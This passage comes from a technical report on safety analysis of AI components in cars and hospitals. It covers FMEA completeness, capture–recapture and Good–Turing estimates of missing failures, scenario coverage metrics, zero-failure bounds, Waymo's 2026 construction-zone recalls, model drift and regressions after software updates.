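Both groups largely overlooked communication between the service and patients' family doctors, which investigations of earlier incidents had identified as a key problem. They had worked from a diagram that showed only the steps under the service's own control. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise. Adding more experts who used the same diagram would not fix this kind of gap. A team that analyses a lidar detector from a diagram of the perception software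 could overlook the driver in the same way.

### Estimating how many failures are still missing

The overlap between two lists of failures can be used to estimate roughly how many failures are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If the share is small, the population must be much larger than the first catch. Potts and colleagues applied the method to their two workshops and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the groups had found about 110.

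Kornek and colleagues did not make such an estimate for Erlangen, so the following calculation is new, though it uses their counts. The experts listed 23 failure modes. Reports pointed to 27, of which 11 were on the experts' list and 16 were additions. If the reports reveal a random selection of all N failure modes, the experts should have listed about the same share of the reported ones as of the whole:

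11 ÷ 27 ≈ 23 ÷ N, so N ≈ 23 × 27 ÷ 11 ≈ 56

The two sources together found 39 failures, which leaves about 17 that neither has found. Because the numbers are small, the 95% interval for the total runs from about 39 to 71 from chance alone, so the combined list could be nearly complete.

The estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that the sources are independent. The buttons on the Erlangen reporting screen, one for each listed failure, probably led staff to report some failures they would otherwise have ignored. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, describe a similar problem in estimates of how many people use drugs. When one service refers people to another, the referral puts them on both lists, which can seriously bias the estimate. If three of the 11 matches in Erlangen appeared only because of the buttons, then without the buttons the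 reports would have pointed to 24 failure modes, with eight matches, and the estimate would rise to 69.

Conspicuous failures are also easy for both experts and staff to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further. Other influences reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. A hospital takes precautions against the failures on its list, so fewer of them occur and appear in reports. Experts may also neglect delays, which are common in reports. Four of the 16 additions in Erlangen had no listed effect worse than a delay. Two sources alone cannot show which influences are stronger, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies, recommends at least three.

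The same calculation for Yang's study gives 63 × 33 ÷ 20, or about 104 failure modes, compared with the 76 known. The reports in that study were historical, so the FMEA list probably did not influence them. Both totals depend on how finely the teams divide their failures, and neither measures how dangerous the missing ones are.

### The missing test for AI components

No published study appears to compare an expert FMEA of an AI component with failure modes that other people derived independently from data. Nair and colleagues compared experts with language models, not with records, and Zhang's benchmark for error slices left out errors that were not on the experts' list.

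The closest test of this question comes from the university hospital in Würzburg, Germany. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) examines an AI-driven system that adapts a radiotherapy plan to the day's scan while the patient lies on the treatment table. The team had listed 122 failure modes before the system was first used. In the first year, which included 400 adaptive sessions, staff recorded 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatments.

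Many of the failures that experts expected occurred or nearly did. In adaptive treatments, the software outlined the target poorly in 24 cases, making this the most frequent irregularity. The closest row in the FMEA, "software-generated target volumes incorrect", ranked below 20th in the first analysis and rose to 19th in the second. The experts had foreseen the failure but may have underrated it.

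Other failures surprised them. Sometimes a target that had barely fitted the treatment field no longer fitted on the day, and the machine could not extend the field during the session. A few stray clicks could also freeze outlines that the software was supposed to recalculate each time. The second-highest risk in the new analysis was that staff might forget to record a dose by hand in another system. The first analysis could not have included this risk because, according to Wegener and colleagues, it came with workflow steps that the hospital introduced later.

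Wegener and colleagues do not say how many of the 66 irregularities they had foreseen, so the study has no figure to compare with the hospital percentages. Largely the same team wrote both lists, and it changed the rating scale in between, so the ranks are only roughly comparable. The records were unusually full, though, with one irregularity for every six adaptive sessions, whereas staff in Erlangen reported one treatment-delivery incident for every 1,700 sessions. The adaptive workflow is newer and more complicated, which may explain some of the difference, but the Würzburg staff also filled in a spreadsheet after every session instead of reporting only when they chose to, so fewer problems went unrecorded.

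National databases have been little help so far. Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, collected 300 failure modes from 11 studies of adaptive systems and searched two incident databases for relevant reports. They found only two reports, which the published analyses already covered and which are too few to show that the lists are complete. One of the 11 studies, *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis* (Zheng, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), includes only failures that occurred. Someone could check how many of these failures the other teams had predicted for the same machine, but Balaji and colleagues pooled the lists instead.

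A developer could answer this question experimentally for one component, such as the lidar detector. Two expert teams would each write an FMEA without seeing any test results, and two other teams would each derive failure modes from recordings without seeing an expert list. All four would use the same definition of a failure mode and the same level of detail. Judges who did not know where each row came from would then match rows across the lists. Because there are two teams of each kind, the developer could see whether the experts' lists differ more from the data-derived lists than lists of the same kind differ from each other.

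The developer would then run the detector on new drives and have people label a random sample in full, including stretches where nothing seemed to go wrong. Each list's score would be the share of the new failures it had predicted, with severe failures weighted more heavily. Telling a list that predicts 80% of failures from one that predicts 60% would take about 80 different failures, roughly twice as many as in the largest comparison in the table above. The developer could not change the detector until the test ended, because fixing a predicted failure would remove the evidence that the prediction was right.

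## Can data coverage show that the hazards have been found?

A developer who compares failure lists, or tests them on new drives, learns how many failures each list missed but still has to decide when to stop looking. Makers of automated cars often base that decision on coverage, the percentage of a stated set of conditions or situations that appears in their data. Coverage is easy to report and, unlike a count of miles, can reach 100%.

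High coverage shows that the data match the list, but not that the list is complete. Suppose the team testing the lidar detector lists dry roads, rain, fog and snow, and collects a thousand recordings of each. Its coverage is 100%. But tyres also throw up spray after the rain has stopped. Spray is not on the list, so the team doesn't know whether any recordings contain it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

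ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are invented, and the summary of the standard's aims comes from *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024).

| Scenario | Example for the lidar detector | Aim |
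|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A dry motorway in daylight | No reduction needed |
| Known, hazardous | Heavy spray, once the team has measured the misses | Evaluate the risk and change the system until it is acceptable |
| Unknown, hazardous | A trailer loaded with cars, which nobody thought of and the detector misses | Show by testing that the risk is acceptably low |
| Unknown, not hazardous | A carnival float, which nobody thought of but the detector finds | No reduction needed |

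Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of each area in the standard's diagram of the four classes represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A developer who discovers fifty hazardous scenarios that each arise once a century shrinks the unknown area but hardly makes the car safer.

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that the SOTIF standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no measure of how completely a set of scenarios represents the real world, and no method for working out how many hazardous scenarios exist. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and found that methods based on recordings concentrate on moving road users. Methods based on expertise, or on systematically combining elements, also cover weather and temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites. A team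 that takes all its scenarios from recordings could therefore have many scenarios with vehicles cutting in but very few with roadworks.

### Four measures of coverage

The best case for measuring coverage comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) argue that a safety assessment is only as trustworthy as the choice of scenarios it uses. They want a coverage percentage that can reach 100% in practice. This rules out measuring the share of failures found, because nobody knows how many failures there are in total.

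They group scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and add tags for details, such as "truck". Their first measure checks whether the data contain enough examples of every tag in every category:

tag coverage = sum over all tag–category pairs of min(n, scenarios in that pair) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here n is the number of examples the team wants for each pair. Taking the minimum prevents a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. For example, two tags and two categories make four pairs. If n = 10 and the pairs have 500, 40, 10 and 2 examples, coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 2) ÷ 40, or 80%.

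The other measures check whether the categories account for everything in the recordings:

time coverage = moments that fall in at least one scenario ÷ all recorded moments

actor coverage = relevant road users with a main part in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant road users

The team decides which road users are relevant, for instance every vehicle that comes within 50 metres of the car. The last measure, actor-over-time coverage, is the share of its relevant time that each relevant road user spends in a scenario, averaged over all relevant road users. A vehicle that is in a scenario only while it is far away, and not while it is alongside the car, raises actor coverage but not this measure.

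De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extracted about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories.

With 18 tags and n = 10, tag coverage was 100%. With n = 100, it falls to 96.6%, calculated from the published counts. Even with coverage this high, the rarest pair of tags has only 12 examples, in which the car changes lane ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right. Driving software that handled all 12 safely could still fail in up to 22% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

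The 18 tags describe the type, position, speed and movement of other vehicles. None describes weather, light or the road surface, so we could not tell from even a perfect score whether the data cover spray. De Gelder and colleagues recommend deriving the tags from the operational design domain, which would add weather, but someone still has to write the description of that domain.

### From 75% to 100%

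About 75% of the recorded moments fell in one of the ten categories. In the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything the categories covered. When de Gelder and colleagues added the category "no leading vehicle", time coverage rose to 100%.

This check was worth making because the missing 25% could have contained a common manoeuvre that nobody had listed. It turned out to be driving with no vehicle ahead. The rise to 100% shows little more than that, because it involved no new recordings and nearly follows from the definitions. A car either has a vehicle ahead or does not, and a vehicle ahead must be cruising, accelerating or decelerating, which were already categories. Almost any motorway recording would score close to 100% on such a list.

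The new category also combines very different moments, such as an empty road at dawn and an open lane with a lost exhaust pipe lying in it. De Gelder and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a list with only "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would reach 100% immediately. They also warn that the score will rise if software detects scenarios that never happened.

Actor coverage is harder to raise in this way. An open lane contains no vehicle to count, so adding "no leading vehicle" leaves actor coverage unchanged. Actor coverage was 100% for vehicles ahead in the same lane within 10 metres, but fell when de Gelder and colleagues included vehicles further ahead, in other lanes or behind. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps than for proving that none remain. For example, no category included a vehicle two lanes away as a main actor, although a driver crossing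 two lanes at once would start there. A team could add a category for this case and perhaps a new FMEA row.

De Gelder and colleagues treat completeness, including whether the data contain all the relevant details, as a separate question and leave its measurement to future research. They also point out that a car has to cope with the conditions it meets, which may differ from those in its operational design domain.

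### Labelling a whole fleet's recordings

Measuring coverage requires someone to label the recordings. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, reports that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label each scene. Its list of 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path, comes from a US study of human drivers.

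SCOUT is a small model that identifies conflicts in driving scenes from features the car's perception software has already computed. It was trained on labels from a much larger model that reads images and text. The larger model was trained on 8,000 labelled scenes and then labelled another 80,000. SCOUT takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the larger model. It found 79% of the conflicts, and 82% of the labels it assigned were correct, averaged over four groups of conflicts. The reference labels came mostly from automated rules designed by experts, so these figures measure agreement with the rules more than with careful human viewing.

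Labelling errors matter most for rare conflicts. If a conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes but the model wrongly reports it in one scene in 1,000, the team would count 90 examples and consider the conflict covered. SCOUT may also miss what the perception software misses, because it cannot label a motorcycle that leaves no trace in the features. It can show a team which of the 68 types are scarce in its data, but it cannot propose new types.

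### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, doubt that any affordable collection of data can find enough of the unknown hazards. They imagine a developer with 100 million miles of road data, 10 billion miles of simulation based on those data, and 10 million miles of test drives to check the simulation. An event that happens once in 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data and a 90% chance of being absent from the test drives. If the road data lack the event, the simulation probably will too.

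One such event would matter little, but there may be many. The table compares two invented cases. In both, a car meets some rare hazard once every 100,000 miles on average, and the developer fixes every kind it has seen. One case has 1,000 kinds of hazard, each arising once in 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 10 billion miles.

| Miles of data collected | Miles between unseen hazards, 1,000 kinds | Miles between unseen hazards, 100,000 kinds |
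|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 272,000 | 101,000 |
| 200 million | 739,000 | 102,000 |
| 1 billion | 2.2 billion | 111,000 |

With 1,000 kinds, a billion miles of data practically solves the problem. With 100,000 kinds, the developer makes about 9,500 fixes and reduces the hazard rate by less than a tenth. The second case is a heavy tail, in which much of the risk comes from events that are individually very rare. Coverage does not distinguish the two cases, because if the developer lists each kind as it turns up, the data cover 100% of the list in both.

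Driving further is also difficult because developers keep changing the software, and Koopman and Wagner think developers could not afford to repeat a full road campaign before every update. They conclude that developers will have to decide whether to launch with too little evidence for high confidence. They show what follows if the tail is heavy, but they do not measure how heavy it is.

### Hazards in which no component fails

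A different objection comes from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as a result of inadequate control, which can arise even if every part works as specified. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including software, drivers and remote staff, and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask what would happen if the controller:

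- did not give it
- gave it when it should not
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long

They then work out how each unsafe command could come about.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping. A developer could have tested the water detector at every depth on their list without finding this defect, because the detector worked and the fault was in how the car responded.

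An earlier recall concerned Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, so that aim may have conflicted with staying stopped for the bus.

These examples are evidence against measuring coverage one component at a time. They are weaker evidence against testing the whole car, because anyone watching the car drive into the water would have seen the problem. But hazards that depend on combinations of conditions are hard to cover by testing, because 30 conditions form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

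STPA does not guarantee a complete list either, because experts draw the diagram and can leave something out, as happened in the London warfarin workshops. STPA also gives no failure rates. Its four questions are probably most useful to an FMEA team in the rows for planning software, where correct inputs can still lead to an unsafe decision.

### Can a developer manage without a complete list?

One reply to the heavy-tail argument is to list dangerous behaviours, as BMW did, instead of their causes, which can make the list much shorter. "Does not brake for a stationary object" is one dangerous behaviour with perhaps thousands of triggering conditions. Experts have a reasonable chance of listing most of the behaviours, and the frequency of each behaviour then includes cases caused by unlisted conditions. The developer can also add general safeguards, such as slowing down whenever the sensors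 disagree, which may work in conditions nobody has thought of. But these safeguards require the car to detect that something is wrong, and slowing down is not always enough, as the flooded road example shows.

Koopman and Wagner propose launching a car while its safety is still uncertain if the developer expects it to be safe enough and commits to learning from use. Their approach combines as much testing as is feasible, rigorous engineering, monitoring in the field and a strong safety culture. The developer investigates near misses as well as crashes. Near misses should be much more common, so the developer can correct their causes before many people are hurt. Koopman and Wagner warn developers not to lower their initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

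This is a sensible way to handle a moderate number of unknown hazards. But if the tail is as heavy as in the 100,000-kind case, correcting each hazard after it appears achieves very little. Monitoring would then be useful mainly for showing whether the total risk is tolerable, and the developer would need general safeguards or a narrower operational design domain to reduce that risk.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

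A developer can estimate how much is still unseen without knowing what it is. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all observations

The share of observations whose kind appears exactly once in the data estimates how often a new kind turns up. This is because, if we set aside each observation in turn and compare it with the rest, only those observations would have been new.

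The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two invented cases. After 100 million miles, the developer has seen about 1,000 rare events in either case. With 1,000 kinds, about 368 will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 37%. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 99%. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess whether the tail is heavy, provided the developer logs rare events that cause no crash and classifies them consistently.

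Two experts proposed triggering conditions for Adee's team at Bosch, and their proposals allow the same estimate. The team did not publish this estimate, which is calculated here from its counts. The experts made 90 proposals of ten kinds, and only one kind, a divider on the road, came up exactly once. The chance that the next proposal would be of a new kind is therefore about 1 in 90, or 1.1%.

That figure is rough because it rests on a single condition, so the true chance could easily be several times higher. The 90 proposals also came from only 33 scenes, and counting scenes instead gives 1 in 33, or 3%. The figure also depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. "Vehicle dimensions" came up 20 times, but if the experts had split it into particular vehicle shapes, some of those would probably have appeared only once.

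Even a precise estimate would apply only to driving similar to that in the data. Less than half a percent of Bosch's data points came from urban roads, so a car in a city might encounter new conditions every day without contradicting the 1.1% figure.

The estimate also doesn't account for severity. A divider and a child on the road each count as one observation, so the unseen 1% could include the most dangerous condition. An FMEA team could use the estimate to decide whether to inspect more highway scenes, but not to conclude that its list of hazards is complete.

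### How much a clean record proves

A developer can also put a limit on the total failure rate without listing any hazards. If failures arise independently at a constant rate r, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives

95% upper bound on the rate = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Demonstrating the motorway target of 10⁻⁶ severe collisions an hour would therefore take three million hours of driving without one. Fifty test cars driving 12 hours a day would need almost 14 years. A fleet of 4,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's, would need eight weeks, provided the software did not change. A single severe collision would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

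The bound includes unknown hazards, which is an advantage over a coverage score, but it applies only to the mix of conditions in those hours. Three million clean hours on city streets provide very little evidence about motorways. A team needs to measure coverage to know which conditions its hours contain, so the two methods work best together.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo has far more driving data than any other developer discussed here. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways that November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past a highway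 patrol vehicle holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued after earlier corrections.

The recall documents show how often this happened. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July. It also draws on two accounts of the November recall, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

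| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or construction zones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, then a software update, on all driverless cars by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Another software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California's ban on 11 November, a nationwide freeway pause, and a recall of 4,488 cars |

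The good crash record and the ban are compatible. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo used freeways in five of its 13 areas. Most of the 270 million miles were therefore probably driven on other roads. If 5% were on freeways (an invented share), a kind of accident that had never happened there could still occur as often as once every 4.5 million freeway miles. The same calculation for the full distance would give a limit of once every 90 million miles.

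This failure would not have appeared in crash counts either. According to Rivers, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the last 11 entries. An FMEA team that took its rows only from injury crashes would have had no reason to add "enters a closed lane", even though a car driving at speed towards road workers deserves a very high severity rating.

The documents are vague about the cause. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, which Waymo attributes to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to failing to recognise the construction zone, or to both. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause blank in both the June and July versions. Wilkins quotes the November notice on "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and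 response.

An engineer would enter these explanations in different rows. If the cars failed to recognise the zone, the engineer would enter a performance limitation, with the arrangement of signs or cones as the triggering condition, and collect more recordings. If the cars detected the cones but gave more weight to avoiding something else, better recognition alone would not help, and an analyst using STPA would have a better chance of finding the problem. The June update addressed both problems, so it does not show which mattered more.

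The case is weaker evidence for the heavy-tail argument than it first appears, because construction zones are common and any competent group of experts would list them. The public documents do not show whether Waymo had listed the hazard before April, but it certainly knew about it after April, and 18 more cars entered closures. In ISO 21448's terms, the scenario had become known but remained hazardous. The first 13 entries alone would have met a coverage target of ten examples for "construction zone".

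The category may still have a heavy tail. Each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs, lights and parked trucks, and a fix for one may not work for another. The documents don't describe the layouts in enough detail to check this.

Waymo responded to events without waiting for injuries, much as Koopman and Wagner recommend, but it was hard to tell whether the corrections had worked. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the documents list no further entries until October. Even if there were none in those 14 weeks, the zero-failure bound would allow a rate of up to one every 33 days. The lack of listed entries was therefore weak evidence that the June update had solved the problem.

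California will lift its ban once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Counting closures instead of days would be a better test. Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without an entry to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet. The encounters should be at different closures, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, as the seven entries on 18 May suggest. Most of the encounters would have to take place on test tracks or in simulation while the ban and Waymo's own pause last.

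## Do past rates and simulated results hold for the system in use?

Waymo's results from test tracks and simulation will be of little use if its cars behave differently on real roads. Any occurrence rating taken from data carries a similar risk. A team that measures its lidar detector's miss rate in spray assumes that the detector, the roads and the traffic will stay much the same. But the surroundings may gradually change, the developer may replace the model, or the measurement may come from a simulator that leaves something out.

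According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), calculations with a constant failure rate suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. The bound applied to Waymo's 14 weeks without a listed entry assumes a constant failure rate.

### Drift around an unchanged model

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts which hospital patients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. Nobody retrained the models or changed their inputs or alert thresholds during the study.

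Kopanitsa measured both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match the actual frequencies. Analysts usually check it by fitting a line:

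log-odds of the actual outcome = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

| System | AUROC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
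| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, System A ranked patients almost as well as before, but its calibration slope had already fallen by more than the margin of error. Its intercept later reached −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from one fitted line (the paper does not give the equation), a predicted risk of 80% then corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. A hospital that monitored only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have noticed these errors late.

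System D fits the pattern less well because its AUROC fell the most of the four systems, by 0.07, while its slope fell the least. A team should therefore monitor both measures.

Loss of calibration was more closely associated with changes in workflow than with changes in patients. The standardised coefficients ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs, all clearly below zero, and from −0.03 to −0.06 for patient demographics, none distinguishable from zero. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, operational measures explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, compared with 5% to 7% for patient measures.

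These are associations, and monthly figures give only about two dozen points per system. The model may also have influenced the outcomes, as Kopanitsa acknowledges. If System A's warnings led staff to treat patients earlier, fewer of them would have needed intensive care, and the model would seem to overestimate risk. Successful early treatment could therefore explain part of the apparent drift.

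Missing and late inputs increased before or alongside the loss of calibration. A hospital can see them immediately, whereas outcomes take one to three days to arrive for System A and two to eight weeks for System C. Early warning is therefore most useful for systems like C, but loss of calibration was most strongly associated with missing inputs in A and B, whose outcomes arrive within two weeks.

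The table turns these findings into FMEA rows. The wording and some of the causes are an interpretation.

| Failure mode | Likely cause | Effect | How staff could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong risk while still ranking patients well | Care or record-keeping changes after validation | Too many or too few patients cross the alert threshold | Regular calibration checks |
| Scores a patient without recent vital signs or test results | Staff enter data later, or the laboratory is slower | A deteriorating patient gets an outdated score | Monitoring of missing and late inputs |
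| Ranks patients wrongly from their scans | Software extracts incomplete features from the images | Radiologists see a misleading risk estimate | Monitoring of missing features, then AUROC once outcomes arrive |
| Staff keep using a model that has deteriorated | Outcomes take weeks to arrive, and nobody acts on missing inputs | Wrong scores continue to influence care | Preset limits on missing and late inputs that trigger a review |

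The published results do not include the number of patients missed at the alert threshold, so a team cannot convert the results directly into occurrence ratings. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was already 0.08 lower in the first three months than at validation, so a rating may need checking that early.

### When the old record covers a different model

A company can make a proven-in-use argument, which treats a product's long record of safe use as evidence of safety. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the incident rates that ISO 26262, the car safety standard, allows for this argument. They range from 1,000 per billion hours at level A, the least demanding safety level, to 1 per billion hours at level D. To demonstrate these rates with 95% confidence, a company would need about three million hours without an incident for level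 A and three billion for level D.

In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) worked out when such arguments are valid. Software gives the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs, so its failures look random only because the inputs vary. If failures are rare and independent, and the mix of inputs stays the same, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution and the past rate predicts the future one. In practice, the company must operate the product in a typical environment and record every failure and all the hours of use. It must also leave the software unchanged, since even a bug fix usually makes it a different component.

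Software can fail when its environment changes, as happened when engineers reused navigation software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. Ariane 5's greater horizontal acceleration produced values that the software could not handle, and both the main and the backup computer crashed on the first flight in 1996. Schäbe and Braband point out that a perfect record on Ariane 4 would have been no protection.

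These conditions are hard to meet with a trained model. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that frequent retraining conflicts with the standards, which require identical software and processors and a long history, such as a year or more. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that carrying reliability data from one machine-learning version to the next is probably infeasible because engineers cannot explain the models well enough.

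A new version that is better on average can still make a particular failure more common. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions*, ran two versions of a commercial tuberculosis screening program on the same chest X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam. The program scores each image, and clinics send people who score above a threshold for a laboratory test. The newer version had a slightly higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.76).

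| Version | Threshold | Tuberculosis cases missed (of 280) | Others flagged (of 2,428) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.217 | 27 | 1,315 |
| New | 0.217 | 10 | 1,868 |
| New | 0.480 | 27 | 1,380 |

The new version gave higher scores to nearly everyone. A clinic that kept the old threshold would have missed fewer cases but ordered 36% more laboratory tests. In an FMEA, "misses tuberculosis" would need a lower occurrence rating and "flags a person without tuberculosis" a higher one. With the threshold reset, the two versions did not differ significantly. Most people in the sample had already had a suspicious X-ray, so these rates do not apply to general screening, but the comparison between versions is sound.

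The update also suggests adding a row for "clinic keeps the old threshold after an update". Codlin and colleagues say developers have given little guidance on how their software changes between versions, which makes this mistake easy to make. A clinic could prevent it by testing each new version on its own labelled X-rays before switching.

Other regressions cannot be fixed by correcting a single setting. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open language models. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on a programming test, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the usable problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. They also tested whether warning signs, such as low confidence, could predict which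 answers an update would break. None worked for every task and every update. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the share of broken answers may differ today.

### Discounting the old evidence or measuring again

Discarding all earlier evidence after every change would be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose giving earlier evidence partial weight. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

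Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. Without winter data, that distribution puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.83

Winter data help indirectly, because a failure-free winter makes a high winter failure rate unlikely, and therefore a high summer rate too if summer is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Repeating the worst-case calculation with their inputs gives about 160, so on either figure a winter scenario counts for less than a fifth of a summer one. The repeated calculation also gives confidence levels of 0.83 without the winter data and 0.85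 with them, lower than the published 0.844 and 0.899.

They leave software updates to future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier research that argues from safe operation before a change to safety after it, but this research assumes the change is an improvement. For a trained model, that assumption is the one most in doubt. The newer X-ray software was better on average, yet at the old threshold it flagged many more people without tuberculosis. An FMEA team would have to justify the claim that the new version is no worse for each row separately.

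Measuring again is often easier for perception software. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, note that engineers can run different algorithms on the same recorded sensor data. A team with labelled recordings of spray can therefore measure the miss rate of each new version of its lidar detector without more driving. The recordings are much less useful if the sensors change, or if developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on them.

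Engineers need simulation or a test track to see how the car's own actions would change what happens next, because replaying a recording cannot show this. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns a failure found in simulation into a family of similar scenarios, which engineers can rerun after each update to check whether the cause of the failure remains. Rerunning only the tests for the changed part is risky because, according to *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), the usual assumption that a change has only local effects does not hold for autonomous systems.

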